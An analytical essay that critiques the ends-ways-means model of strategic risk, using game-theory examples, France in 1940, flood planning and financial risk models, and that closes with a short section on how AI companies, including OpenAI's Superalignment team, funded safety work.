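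If the inference is right, the danger is that planners will close the gap only on paper. When the town's engineers must treat both the 1,000 homes and the £12m as fixed, they can change only the cost per home. They may find a method that really costs £12,000 per home, or they may persuade themselves that the old wall costs that little, and the plan will balance either way. An outside engineer with no stake in the scheme could check the estimate. The engineers could also give the council three costed versions of the plan, one changing the ends, one the ways and one the means, so that the people who control the ends and the means have to turn down those changes themselves.

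## Risk that an opponent creates

The outcome of a campaign depends on both sides' plans, so even a careful check of a general's own plan leaves part of the risk unexamined. Lykke's tilt reflects the ends, ways and means of only one side. Two strategies with the same ends, ways and means can therefore have the same tilt but very different chances of failure, depending on what their opponents do.

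War College instructors partly accept this. They teach that an opponent also sets objectives, works out concepts and allocates resources, so a strategist must consider six variables instead of three. Three variables make three pairs, but six make fifteen, and nine of those pair a variable from one side with a variable from the other. The most important of the nine is usually ways against ways, such as a line of forts against an army that intends to go around it. But the instructors discuss the opponent only as a reason why risk is hard to assess, and they still define risk by the balance among one side's objectives, concepts and resources.

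Elkus (2014), in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, argues that a strategist can balance ends, ways and means "in a catastrophically bad fashion" and survive because the opponent has balanced them even worse. By the same reasoning, though Elkus doesn't say so, a well-matched plan can lose to a better one. He doubts that balancing can be treated as a procedure for producing good strategies when the result depends on something the strategist doesn't control. He also thinks that balancing is a poor way to explain history, because anyone who knows who won can always say that the winner balanced ends, ways and means and the loser didn't.

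If Elkus is right, balance doesn't guarantee success and isn't always necessary for it. Balance is still useful, because a well-balanced plan would probably have beaten the same incompetent opponent with fewer losses and less effort than the bad plan that happened to work.

### Plans and strategies

Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, gives the most careful version of the objection. He finds two logics in Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of violence to impose one's will on the enemy. Instrumental logic is about using something to achieve a purpose, and adversarial logic is about an enemy who resists and has purposes of his own. Violence with only one of these logics would not be war. A massacre, for example, may have a purpose but involve no contest.

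In Milevski's view, the ends, ways, means model deals with the first logic and "says nothing about the adversarial logic of strategy". A planner who uses it alone can pick a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work against an opponent trying to defeat it. Milevski points out that Liddell Hart and Wylie, like Lykke, defined strategy without mentioning an enemy. Beaufre did mention one, calling strategy a dialectic of two opposing wills that use force to settle their dispute.

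Milevski quotes Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the War College, who thinks a plan is enough when there is no rival and that only a competitive environment calls for a strategy. In this sense the flood town needs only a plan. The river may rise higher than the engineers expect, but unlike an opponent, it can't study their design and find a way around the wall.

Commanders can make the opposite mistake and concentrate on the enemy until they lose sight of the purpose. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks told the Pentagon's deputy secretary to keep Washington focused on policy and strategy and leave him to run the war. Milevski thinks this attitude separates winning battles from the purpose of fighting them. Lykke's model protects fairly well against this mistake, which is a reason to add the opponent to the model rather than discard it.

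### Two routes

A small game shows how much it matters to leave out the opponent. A defender has enough troops to guard only one of two routes, and an attacker will come by one of them. The defender's chance of holding is 0.9 if he has guarded the route the attacker takes and 0.2 if he has not.

Suppose the defender always guards the same route and the attacker knows it. The attacker takes the other, and the defender holds with a chance of 0.2. If the defender instead picks a route at random, with equal chances, and keeps the choice secret, he holds with a chance of 0.55 whichever way the attacker comes:

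0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The ends and means are the same in both cases, though choosing at random could count as a different way. But risk can differ even when the ways are also the same. A defender who guards only the northern route has a 0.9 chance of holding against an attacker from the north and a 0.2 chance against one from the south. His ends, ways and means are the same in both battles, so any measure based only on them would give both the same risk.

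Now give the defender more troops, so that he holds with a chance of 0.95 if he guesses right and 0.4 if he guesses wrong:

| | Smaller force | Larger force |
|---|---|---|
| Always guards the same route | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Picks a route at random | 0.55 | 0.675 |

The reinforcements double the predictable defender's chance of holding, but he still does worse than an unpredictable defender who received none. Information matters as much. If spies tell the attacker the defender's random choice half the time, the smaller force has only a 0.375 chance of holding. If its own spies discover the attacker's route, its chance is 0.9.

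Blanken (2012), in *Reconciling Strategic Studies…with Itself*, explains why ordinary risk calculations miss the risk that an opponent creates. He separates chance, as in a slot machine, from what he calls strategic uncertainty, which arises when self-interested players jointly determine the result, as in noughts and crosses. Poker has both. A staff can use past breakdown rates to plan for truck failures, but it can't predict an enemy's choice the same way, because the enemy may be responding to the staff's plan.

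Blanken thinks randomness is useful only for the uncertainty it creates in the enemy's mind, and he doesn't advise generals to make decisions by chance. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies worked hard to make the Germans expect an invasion near Calais. The Germans fortified both Calais and Normandy and held back tanks they needed in Normandy. At Kursk in 1943, by contrast, the Germans did little to hide where they would attack, and the Soviet army was ready for them.

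### A good road and a bad one

The American strategist Edward Luttwak, whom Blanken discusses, imagines an army that can advance along a broad paved road or a narrow unpaved one. In war the narrow road may be the better choice because the enemy is less likely to defend it.

The game can include this. Suppose the bad road slows the attacker so much that the defender holds it with a chance of 0.6 even when he has left it unguarded:

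| | Attack on the good road | Attack on the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the good road | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Defender guards the bad road | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If the defender always guards the good road, the attacker takes the bad one and the defender has a 0.6 chance of holding. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose which road to guard, the attacker takes the good road and the chance of holding falls to 0.55, so here an even split is worse than being predictable. The defender's best plan is to guard the good road 70 per cent of the time. His chance of holding is then 0.69 whichever road the attacker takes, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 both equal 0.69.

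The attacker's best plan is odder, since he should take the bad road 70 per cent of the time. If he used the good road more than 30 per cent of the time, he would help a defender who mostly guards it. Luttwak's paradox therefore follows from ordinary calculation by both sides.

Blanken borrows from game theory the idea of a dominated strategy, one that gives a worse result than some alternative whatever the opponent does. Taking a road that no army can use is a dominated strategy, so a defender can safely leave that road open. Before leaving a road unguarded, a staff has to decide whether it is impassable or merely bad, because an opponent might still use a bad road.

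Milevski would object that the game treats 0.9 and 0.2 as given. A poker player can't carry out a raise badly, because the cards decide the rest, but in war how well the troops carry out a decision can change the odds. He is right, so the numbers here only illustrate how the opponent affects risk and don't predict any battle.

### France in 1940

In the spring of 1940 the French and their allies were, on paper, at least as strong as the Germans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018) gives these figures for the western front, except that the aircraft are national totals:

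| | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions | 151 | 135 |
| Tanks (French only on the Allied side) | 3,254 | 2,439 |
| Combat aircraft (French only on the Allied side) | 4,360 | 3,270 |

The aircraft figures overstate French strength in the air, because only about a quarter of French aircraft were in operational units at the front. French fighters also flew an average of 0.9 sorties a day, against 4.0 for German fighters. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, judges the two sides roughly equal in combat power except in the air, where he thinks the Germans had the larger force.

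The Allies expected a long war and meant to hold the Germans for about two years while they built up their forces, then attack. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, believed that the Germans could win a decisive victory only through Belgium, as they had tried in 1914. He planned to send his best mobile troops into Belgium as soon as the Germans invaded it. This would keep the fighting away from France's northern industries and bring the Belgian army, and perhaps the Dutch, into his line. The plan matched ends, ways and means reasonably well, provided the main attack came where he expected.

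Over the winter both sides revised their plans:

| Date | Allies | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Plan E, an advance to the river Escaut, with much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims | Busy in Poland |
| October 1939 to January 1940 | Plan D, drawn up in November, an advance 65 to 95 km further east to the river Dyle, with the Seventh Army now in the line | Three drafts, all with the main attack in Belgium |
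| February 1940 | | Hitler adopts an attack through the Ardennes |
| March 1940 | The Breda variant, which sends the Seventh Army on into the Netherlands | |

In November Gamelin had a fair idea of what the Germans intended. In January a German officer carrying parts of the plan to attack in the north crash-landed in Belgium, which gave the Allies more evidence of it. But Hitler thought a northern attack too predictable. General Erich von Manstein, chief of staff of the army group in the centre, persuaded him to make the main attack through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills between the Maginot Line and the Belgian plain. A month later Gamelin committed his reserve to the far north.

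The French had posted some of their weakest troops opposite the Ardennes because they thought a large army could not get through. In the game's terms, they treated that road as dominated. Liddell Hart had visited the Ardennes in 1928 and reported that people greatly exaggerated the difficulty of crossing it. A German map exercise suggested that tanks could cross in nine days, and the tank commander Heinz Guderian thought he could do it in four.

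On 10 May the Germans attacked in the Netherlands and Belgium, and the Allied armies advanced to meet them. Brown, in a popular history of the campaign, counts 29 German divisions in the northern attack, three of them armoured, and 45 in the centre, seven of them armoured. Guderian's tanks reached Sedan, on the French side of the Ardennes, on the afternoon of 12 May and crossed the river Meuse the next day. When Gamelin received an order to counterattack, he asked "With what?" He still had some reserves, but they were scattered along the front. By 20 May the Germans had reached the Channel and cut off the best Allied troops in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

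The German plan may be an example of Elkus's badly matched strategy that an opponent saves. On 11 May Allied reconnaissance pilots saw columns of tanks on the forest roads, carrying bridging equipment. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser thinks the Allied air forces had a chance to destroy much of the German armour there. The French commander of the north-eastern front ordered most of the bombing moved to the Sedan area, but a subordinate ignored him and sent two-thirds of the air support to Belgium. If the bombers had come, historians might now describe the plan as a reckless attempt to push seven armoured divisions down a few narrow roads.

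### What historians dispute

Historians agree on most of these events but disagree about which of them mattered. Shuster blames the planning, arguing that the Allies set up their own defeat before the fighting began because they prepared for the enemy's most likely course of action and neglected more dangerous ones. In his account, French strategy was already out of balance because Gamelin concentrated his best forces in one place and left too few for the weak centre.

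Frieser puts more weight on what happened after 10 May. According to Naval Institute Press's summary of his book, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, he considers both campaign plans sound and does not think a German victory was inevitable. He attributes the result to how the two armies carried out their plans in the confusion of battle. HistoryNet's review of the book describes the advances to the Dyle and Breda as brilliant manoeuvres "for the wrong side", since they carried the Allies deeper into the trap.

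According to the University of Sydney's review *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, the American historian Ernest May thinks the Allies' main error was misunderstanding Germany's political and military intentions. Other writers attribute France's defeat to political divisions in the country, or to an army that fought slowly and by the book. Air & Space Forces Magazine blames an outdated idea of war and a detached high command, but also credits the Germans with fighting very well.

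These explanations can all be partly true. Shuster's seems the most useful for a planner, because Gamelin could have kept the Seventh Army near Reims without knowing where the Germans would come. But "sound" is a fair word for the Allied plan when judged against the German drafts of that autumn, and it looks foolish mainly beside the German plan that replaced those drafts. Comparing French ends, ways and means with one another could not have settled the matter, because Shuster's explanation depends on the enemy's other options, May's on the enemy's intentions and Frieser's on the fighting itself.

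### An estimate inside the ways

Lykke's own text offers a defence of his model, because it defines a strategic concept as the course of action that a staff accepts as a result of its estimate of the situation. A competent estimate considers the enemy, so the opponent is already part of the ways. If a method was never likely to work against that particular enemy, the model represents the risk as a stool that tilts because its ways leg is too short.

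In War Room, the War College's online journal, Professor Jacqueline Whitt of the college concedes that the model leaves out the adversary, the environment and adaptation. She agrees that any strategy that ignores them will be deficient, but points out that nothing in the model stops a strategist from considering them. She asks readers to picture the stool on a concrete floor and then in a muddy field. Milevski adds that Lykke wrote for experienced officers who would supply the missing context, although critics doubt that every user does.

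This argument defends the model well as a teaching aid, but it weakens the definition of risk as an imbalance. The risk then depends mostly on the quality of the estimate of the opponent, which the stool's tilt does not show. The Allies' estimate in 1940 determined their choice of ways. A planner looking at their stool would have seen a method that suited the aim, and would have had no prompt to ask how sure Gamelin was about Belgium or what would happen if he was wrong.

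A defender can also make an estimate wrong by acting on it. Suppose his staff believes there is an 80 per cent chance that the attacker will come from the north. If he guards the north, his chance of holding is 0.9 against an attack from the north and 0.2 against one from the south, or 0.76 overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). But if the attacker finds out, he comes from the south and the defender's chance of holding falls to 0.2, even if the original estimate was sound.

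### Measuring the gap against the opponent

Another reply is to keep the idea of a gap but measure it against what the opponent can do, much as Lippmann did in his test of solvency. This method catches some serious failures. In 1939, a count of divisions would have shown that Britain could not defend Poland, whatever Hitler intended, and that its guarantee was partly a bluff. Capabilities also change more slowly than intentions and are easier for staffs to assess.

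But a count of forces would have reassured the Allies in 1940. Together they had more divisions than the Germans, and the French alone had more tanks, so by this measure their plan had a surplus. They lacked force at Sedan because Gamelin's choice of ways had put it elsewhere. In the two-route game, counting troops helps to set the chances at 0.9 and 0.2, or at 0.95 and 0.4, but the defender can't learn from the count which of those chances he will get.

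A better version would compare the plan with everything the opponent could do and record the worst result. Suppose the defender's government wants at least a 0.5 chance of holding. Always guarding one route gives a worst case of 0.2, so the plan is 0.3 short. Choosing a route at random gives 0.55, which meets the requirement, and holding the troops back between the two routes might give 0.6 on either. This gap takes the opponent's options into account, and it narrows when the defender improves his method as well as when he gets more men. Blanken thinks this reasoning fits Lykke's model well, with each side's options as the ways, the predicted results depending on the means, and political leaders valuing the results as ends.

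This seems to be the best repair available, but it has two weaknesses. One is that it can take too many resources. A defender who insists on being safe against every option may spread his troops so thinly that he is weak everywhere, and a government that did the same across its foreign policy would never have enough means. Planners therefore have to leave some options out, and they will want to leave out the unlikely ones.

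The other weakness is that planners can only list the options they have thought of. Trencsenyi (2025) describes hypergame theory, an extension of game theory that Bennett proposed for players who understand their situation differently. Each side in a hypergame may have a different list of possible moves. Bennett and Malcolm Dando used the theory in 1979 to study the fall of France. Gamelin's list did not include a serious attack through the Ardennes, so a worst-case calculation would have given much the same result as his estimate.

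### After the plan is set

Even if a staff has a complete list of risks and enough troops, its assessment is accurate only for the day it is made, since an opponent can develop new options, find allies or change its aims. UN forces in Korea faced such a change in November 1950, when the Chinese army attacked in force. The balance of ends, ways and means can therefore shift even if the strategist changes nothing.

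War College instructors answer that strategists should assess risk continuously, adjusting the other variables when something changes. This solves much of the problem when the opponent moves slowly, but it works less well when one side takes longer to adjust than the other. Hitler had months of near-inactivity on the western front to change his plan. Once the fighting began, Gamelin had only days to change his, and his mobile reserve was on its way to the Netherlands.

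The instructors also quote Admiral Wylie, who wrote the spoof on calculated risk. He thought a player with a single strategy runs a great risk because the opponent will soon detect and counter it. He wanted planners to keep a reserve of strategies as well as troops. Each extra strategy takes resources to prepare, so a government can't keep many.

Unlike bad luck, some of an opponent's adaptation is a response to the plan itself. Where the town builds its wall does not affect how wet the winters are, but Gamelin's wish to meet the Germans in Belgium became part of their plan. They designed their northern attack to draw the Allies there, so by carrying out his own plan well, he made theirs more likely to succeed.

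Before it reports any level of risk, a staff could therefore test the plan by asking how it would do if the opponent read it. If the staff expects a northern attack, it gives the defender who always guards the north a 0.9 chance of success, but that chance falls to 0.2 once the attacker has read the plan. The defender who will choose at random on the night loses nothing, because the attacker still doesn't know where he will be. The Maginot Line also passed this test, since the Germans knew exactly where it was and went round it in the campaign's decisive weeks.

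## Uncertainty that balancing cannot remove

A strategist can match ends, ways and means, leave an opponent nothing to exploit, and still fail. The flood town faces a river rather than an opponent, but a council that builds a wall is still betting on how high the water will rise over the next few decades. Even if the council knows the odds, it can be unlucky. If it doesn't know them, or its engineers can't agree on them, it also can't say how likely the wall is to fail.

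### A fully funded wall

Suppose the town finds its missing £8m and builds a wall in front of all 1,000 homes, high enough to hold back a 1-in-100-year flood. The name suggests a flood that comes once a century. According to FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, it is more accurate to speak of a flood with a 1 per cent chance in any given year. If the years are independent, the chance that at least one flood tops the wall within 30 years is:

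1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

American home buyers get the same warning. FloodSmart's *What's Your Flood Risk?* puts the chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage in a high-risk area at 1 in 4, and an older notice, *WARNING*, puts it at 26 per cent.

The town's ends, ways and means now match, but there is still about a one-in-four chance of water in the streets over the 30 years. With more money, the town could build a wall for a 1-in-1,000-year flood, which would have only a 3 per cent chance of being too low at some point in that period. No wall brings the chance to zero, so the council has to pick a height and accept the remaining risk.

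Known odds are easier to manage because people can budget for them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight gave the example of champagne bottles, some of which always burst. A producer who fills thousands knows roughly how many will burst and adds the loss to the price. Fire insurers do the same by pooling many owners who have only one building each. Floods are harder to insure because all the houses behind a flood wall flood on the same night. An insurer who covered only one town could not average out the losses, and would need customers on many other rivers.

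### When the odds themselves are in doubt

Knight kept the word "risk" for chances that people can measure and called the rest "uncertainty". People can measure a chance if they can calculate it, as with a fair die, or if they can count similar cases, as with house fires. They usually can't when the situation is too unusual to have similar cases. Military staffs commonly use "risk" for both.

The town's 1 per cent is an estimate and could be too low. Suppose the engineers have only 40 years of river records, with no flood as high as the planned wall. If the true chance of such a flood is 1 per cent a year, the probability of seeing none in 40 years is about 67 per cent. If the true chance is 3 per cent, that probability is still about 30 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure without ruling out the higher one. The difference is large, because the chance of overtopping within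 30 years is 26 per cent at the lower figure and 60 per cent at the higher. If builders cover the fields upstream with houses, the old record may also no longer reflect how the river floods.

Knight doubted that this changes what people do. He thought someone facing a single decision turns an opinion into rough odds and treats them like any other odds. The council could weight 1 per cent and 3 per cent equally, calculate a 43 per cent chance of overtopping, and carry on planning.

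That is reasonable for a bet that nobody can revise, but most strategies run for years, and doubt about the odds should affect how planners react to events. If the river tops the wall in the third year, a council that was sure of 1 per cent will call it bad luck and rebuild the same wall, while one that had allowed for 3 per cent has reason to think the risk is higher than it hoped. Knight also thought that the errors in a person's decisions tend to cancel out to some extent, and that the only truly isolated decision is one that stakes a whole fortune or a life. A government fighting for survival is in roughly that position, so it can't expect its next war to make up for its errors in this one.

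### Luck and genius

Clausewitz wrote that a commander in battle can see at least half the problem with his own eyes, whereas in strategy "everything has to be guessed at and presumed". War College teaching material notes that he compared war to wrestling, commerce and games of chance, but not to chess. He thought a successful strategist needed "genius", by which he meant enough intellect to keep some sense of the truth amid uncertainty and the courage to act on it. He judged whether commanders had it by their average results. The college tells its students that they can acquire it through study and experience.

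Few commanders fight enough campaigns for an average to mean much. In a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that if the two sides in each battle were evenly matched, one general in 32, or about three in a hundred, would do that by luck.

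The political scientist Richard Betts raised similar doubts in his 2000 article "Is Strategy an Illusion?", which set out ten objections to the idea of strategy. One is that nobody can tell in advance which gambles are reasonable, so people call a strategy wise because it happened to work. Another is that war is too complicated for results to follow from plans.

Britain's decision to fight on in 1940 supports these objections. As France was collapsing, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wanted to find out what peace terms Germany might offer, but Churchill refused. The historian David Reynolds has argued that the policy was right but was chosen for the wrong reasons, because British leaders counted on the German economy being fragile and the United States joining the war soon. Britain ended up on the winning side largely because Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared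 war on the United States that December. Britain's means in 1940 fell far short of its ends, and Churchill could not have predicted either event by comparing them.

Betts still defended strategy, though with modest hopes for it. He argued that leaders have no justification for using force without some reason to think it will achieve its purpose. He thought sensible strategy was difficult and risky but possible, and he was wary of complicated plans, with good reason. If a plan needs five steps to go right and each has an 80 per cent chance, the whole plan works 33 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a plan with three such steps. This answers the objection about complexity well, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about luck, because the planner still can't show beforehand that each step has an 80 per cent chance rather than a 50 per cent one.

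### The risk models of 2008

Mazarr, who wanted to replace "risk" with "sufficiency" as the name for a gap between ends and means, took his warning about numbers from finance, where banks and investment funds had perhaps the most elaborate methods for measuring risk. A risk officer might tell the board that there was a 5 per cent chance of losing more than a quarter of the firm's capital within a year, but such figures depended on markets continuing to behave roughly as they had in the data. Long-Term Capital Management, a fund with two Nobel prize-winners among its partners, lost about $4.6 billion in 1998 when markets behaved differently. In Mazarr's account, estimates for securities built on subprime mortgages, the loans to risky borrowers at the centre of the 2008 crisis, also rested on critical assumptions that senior managers seldom heard about.

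Assuming that mortgage defaults are independent can make a security look much safer than it is. Suppose a simplified security pays investors in full unless more than 10 of its 100 mortgages default, and each mortgage has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the security fails about 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a housing slump, in which each borrower has a 32 per cent chance of defaulting, and that in other years the chance is 2 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but the security now fails in almost every slump, or about 10 per cent of the time. An analyst with data only from years without a slump would have put the chance of failure close to zero.

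Mazarr accepts data-driven analysis where the data suit the question, such as forecasting military personnel costs. He objects to using it the same way to decide the size of the armed forces or whether to invade Syria, where human reactions and disputed values decide much of the outcome. He is right to be cautious, but the analyst in the mortgage example went wrong on a particular assumption, not by using numbers. A manager who saw that assumption written beside the estimate could have asked what would happen if house prices fell everywhere at once.

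### What the Pentagon's assessments missed

In 2016 Freier, Bado and colleagues at the Army War College began studying how the Pentagon assesses risk. They reported the following June, in *At Our Own Peril*, that the assessments focused too much on near-term military threats such as Russia, China and North Korea, had no meaningful connection to concrete defence objectives, and did too little to make the armed forces change. One of the standard diagrams they reviewed was a version of Lykke's stool, which in their view showed risk as "an abstract imbalance".

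Dangers with unknown odds tend to drop out of such a system because of how staffs put the assessments together. Every year the Joint Staff combines reports from the military commands, the services and the defence agencies into one assessment for the defence secretary. The commands worry about wars they might have to fight tonight, and they already have plans for those. Freier and colleagues thought the result was probably a straight-line projection of known dangers. A senior strategist in one of the services told them that nobody in the service departments really speaks for longer-term risks.

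Their example of what this can miss is the Pentagon's guidance for its 2001 defence review, which was published on 22 June 2001 and was based on the idea that American military superiority would discourage new rivals from competing. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington 81 days later. It is a little unfair to expect a planning document to predict the date and method of a surprise attack, and nobody could have put reliable odds on this one. But officials knew about the hazard, because al-Qaeda had already bombed two American embassies in 1998 and a destroyer, the USS Cole, in 2000.

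Freier and colleagues wanted the Pentagon to start from lasting objectives instead of a list of enemies, and ask what could endanger each objective over the next ten years. They surveyed defence and intelligence staffs for possible emergencies and treated the answers as illustrations, not forecasts. They wanted senior leaders to keep discussing the risk in the chosen strategy and to adjust the strategy as they went, and they preferred this discussion to "mathematically rigorous" formats. Discussion probably suits questions with unknown odds better than a score does. But leaders who keep adapting still have to decide which futures to fund preparations for now, and they need some way to compare plans to do that.

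### Reserves, assumptions and thousands of futures

Admiral Wylie's reserve of strategies is useful when the odds are unknown as well as against a clever opponent. He thought that "planning for certitude is the greatest of all military mistakes", and he wanted planners to prepare for a range of wars instead of the one they expected. Lykke made a similar point about nuclear deterrence. If a country has only a strategy for deterring war and deterrence fails, its remaining choices might be to surrender, to accept defeat in stages or to launch everything it has. To have a better choice, it also needs a strategy for fighting, prepared in advance.

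The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, kept such a reserve. In late 1942 its managers did not know which method of making bomb material would work, so they pursued plutonium reactors and separate methods of enriching uranium at the same time. Most of the work on a plutonium bomb went into a gun-like design. In July 1944 scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had to abandon that design because plutonium from the reactors would have gone off too early. But a small group had been working since 1943 on squeezing the plutonium with explosives, and the laboratory reorganised itself around that method. The first bomb tested, a year later, used it.

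Assumption-based planning is a method for deciding which reserves are worth having. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for the US Army. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. They then look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", so that the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, so that plausible events could overturn them while the plan is running. For each of these they do three things, which in the flood town might look like this:

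| Step | Purpose | In the flood town |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a signpost | Give early warning that the assumption is failing | Two floods within ten years that come close to the top of the wall |
| Take a shaping action | Make the assumption more likely to hold | Pay the upstream council to keep its flood meadows free of houses |
| Take a hedging action | Prepare in case it fails | Lay foundations strong enough to carry a taller wall later |

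The Environment Agency's plan for protecting London and the Thames estuary uses a similar approach, tracking sea level and other indicators so that officials can bring work forward or delay it. The method depends on people noticing their own assumptions, which is difficult when everyone involved shares them. Dewar described it in the subtitle of his book as a tool for reducing "avoidable surprises", presumably because he thought that some surprises could not be avoided.

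Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in 2003, uses computers to test a plan in far more possible futures than a committee could discuss. Analysts model how a proposed plan works and run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions. They pick out the runs in which the plan does badly and look for what those runs have in common, then revise the plan and repeat the process. Nobody has to agree on the odds at the start. Leaders first ask which conditions would make the plan fail, and only then debate whether those conditions are likely enough to justify changing it.

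RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They found that its long-term plan did badly mainly when rainfall declined, less of the rain soaked into the groundwater, and climate change cut imported water supplies more than expected, all at the same time. Few people could have put a reliable probability on that combination, but the agency could watch for it. The method's weak point is the model, since a plan can look safe in thousands of runs that all contain the same mistake about how a river or an economy works.

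### A fitted plan and a hedged plan

Comparing two plans across three possible futures shows the main trade-off. Suppose the flood council scores each plan out of 100 for how well it would protect the town. The fitted plan spends everything on a wall designed for the river's recorded behaviour. The hedged plan puts some of the money into stronger foundations, pumps and flood doors, so it protects fewer homes if the river keeps behaving that way.

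| | River as in the records | Higher floods | Much higher floods | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted plan | 90 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Hedged plan | 65 | 60 | 50 | 25 |

A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its score and the best score available in that future. The hedged plan scores 25 less than the fitted one if the river behaves as in the records, but the fitted plan scores 40 less than the hedged one if the floods are much higher. A council that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose the hedged plan.

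A council that knew the odds would compare expected scores instead. Let p be the probability that the river behaves as in the records, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. The expected scores are:

Fitted plan: 90p + 25(1 − p)

Hedged plan: 65p + 55(1 − p)

The 25 and the 55 are each plan's average score in the two wetter futures. If p is the probability that the river behaves as in the past, the plans have equal expected scores when 25p = 30(1 − p), so the fitted plan has the higher expected score only if p is above 30/55, or about 55 per cent. This threshold assumes that the two wetter futures are equally likely. It falls to 44 per cent if the only alternative to the usual floods is higher floods, and rises to 62 per cent if the only alternative is much higher floods.

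People who can't agree on p can still use the threshold, because they only have to agree on whether p is above or below it. If the engineers' estimates range from 70 to 95 per cent, they can still choose the fitted plan. If the estimates range from 40 to 70 per cent, expected scores don't settle the choice, because the hedged plan is 8 points ahead at 40 per cent and the fitted plan is 8.5 points ahead at 70 per cent. The council would then lose about the same by being wrong in either direction, so it has good reason to choose by comparing the plans' worst cases.

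Choosing by the largest regret alone can lead to bad choices, though, because it ignores probability. Without the future of much higher floods, the fitted plan's largest regret is 20 and the hedged plan's is still 25, so the choice flips. Whoever decides which futures belong in the table can therefore decide the answer. A cautious official could tip the choice towards the hedge by adding a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance. If the river is 90 per cent likely to behave as in the past, the hedge gives up about 20 points of expected protection, which is a lot to give up for peace of mind.

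### A hedge on Lykke's stool

Lykke's model handles the hedged plan poorly, because the foundations for a taller wall serve no purpose in the plan the council approved and so look like surplus means. The formula in the Australian Army's journal would count them as risk, and Lippmann's reserve of power would also raise the risk score. By the same reasoning, the small group working on the alternative bomb design at Los Alamos in 1943 was an imbalance in the strategy, and a manager could have restored the balance by moving its members to the main design.

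A defender of Lykke can reply that the planner has left something out. If the council wants protection against several possible rivers, it should write that down, and then the foundations are means that serve a stated purpose. It can write the hedge as an end. Freier and colleagues did something like this when they included creating, preserving and extending military advantage "and options" as their sixth lasting objective for American defence. Or it can write the hedge as a way, such as "build a wall that we can raise within two years". Either change restores the balance without cutting the hedge.

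This reply is correct, but it can excuse too much. If the town had £30m for a £20m wall, the treasurer could describe the idle £10m as options and report perfect balance. It is also hard to fail at an objective like "options", and Freier and colleagues themselves complain that risk assessments lack a connection to concrete objectives. Writing the hedge as a way seems better, because other people can then check it. The council would have to name the futures the foundations are for, the signpost that would trigger the extra height, and what the hedge costs if the river never rises. If an official can't supply those details, the money is probably just spare.

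A few reserves should be exempt from that test. Extra-strong foundations help only against higher water, whereas £1m in the bank can pay for pumps, rebuilding, or an emergency nobody on the council has thought of. Knight allowed for events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. Planners can't name those events in advance, so they have to size a general reserve by cruder measures, such as how large the town's past surprises have been and how much it could afford to lose.

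## How AI companies close the gap between safety aims and resources

The companies that build the most capable AI systems want people to stay in control of AI that may become more capable than its makers. Most of this work is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Nobody can say how many researchers or how much computing power this would take, so the gap has no figure like the town's £8m. The companies admit that the gap exists, though, and since 2023 they have tried most of the moves open to a strategist.

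Neither Lykke nor the companies supply a rule for sorting these decisions. The rule here is a new one, and the companies might dispute the labels it produces:

- A company changes its ends if it promises a different outcome.
- It changes its ways if it pursues the same outcome differently.
- It adds means if it puts in more staff, money, computing power, time or political support.
- It accepts a risk if it acknowledges a gap and leaves it open.

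### A promise of computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a specific amount of resources for a specific safety aim. A new team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute is computing power, chiefly the specialised chips used to train AI models. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on a very large scale.

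The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which the company planned to spread over four years. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 four years later, the pledge would still be 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total.

The team seems never to have received even the compute it was promised, according to half a dozen anonymous people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then broke up the team, about ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

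The team made reasonable progress in the first year of its four-year project. In December 2023 it published an experiment that used a small model in place of a human supervisor and a large one in place of a superhuman AI. The large model learned from the small one's answers, many of them wrong, and still did much better than the small one, though not as well as when it learned from correct answers. OpenAI also offered $10m in grants to outside researchers.

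OpenAI presented the break-up as a change of ways, saying that safety work would be better integrated with the rest of its research. That can be a good argument, since a separate safety team may have little influence on the models the company ships. But it doesn't address the complaint about compute, which concerned means. An account of how much computing time the team used would settle that complaint. A pledge of a share of resources is hard to check unless the company says from the start what it is a share of and who will measure it.

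### A pledge to stop

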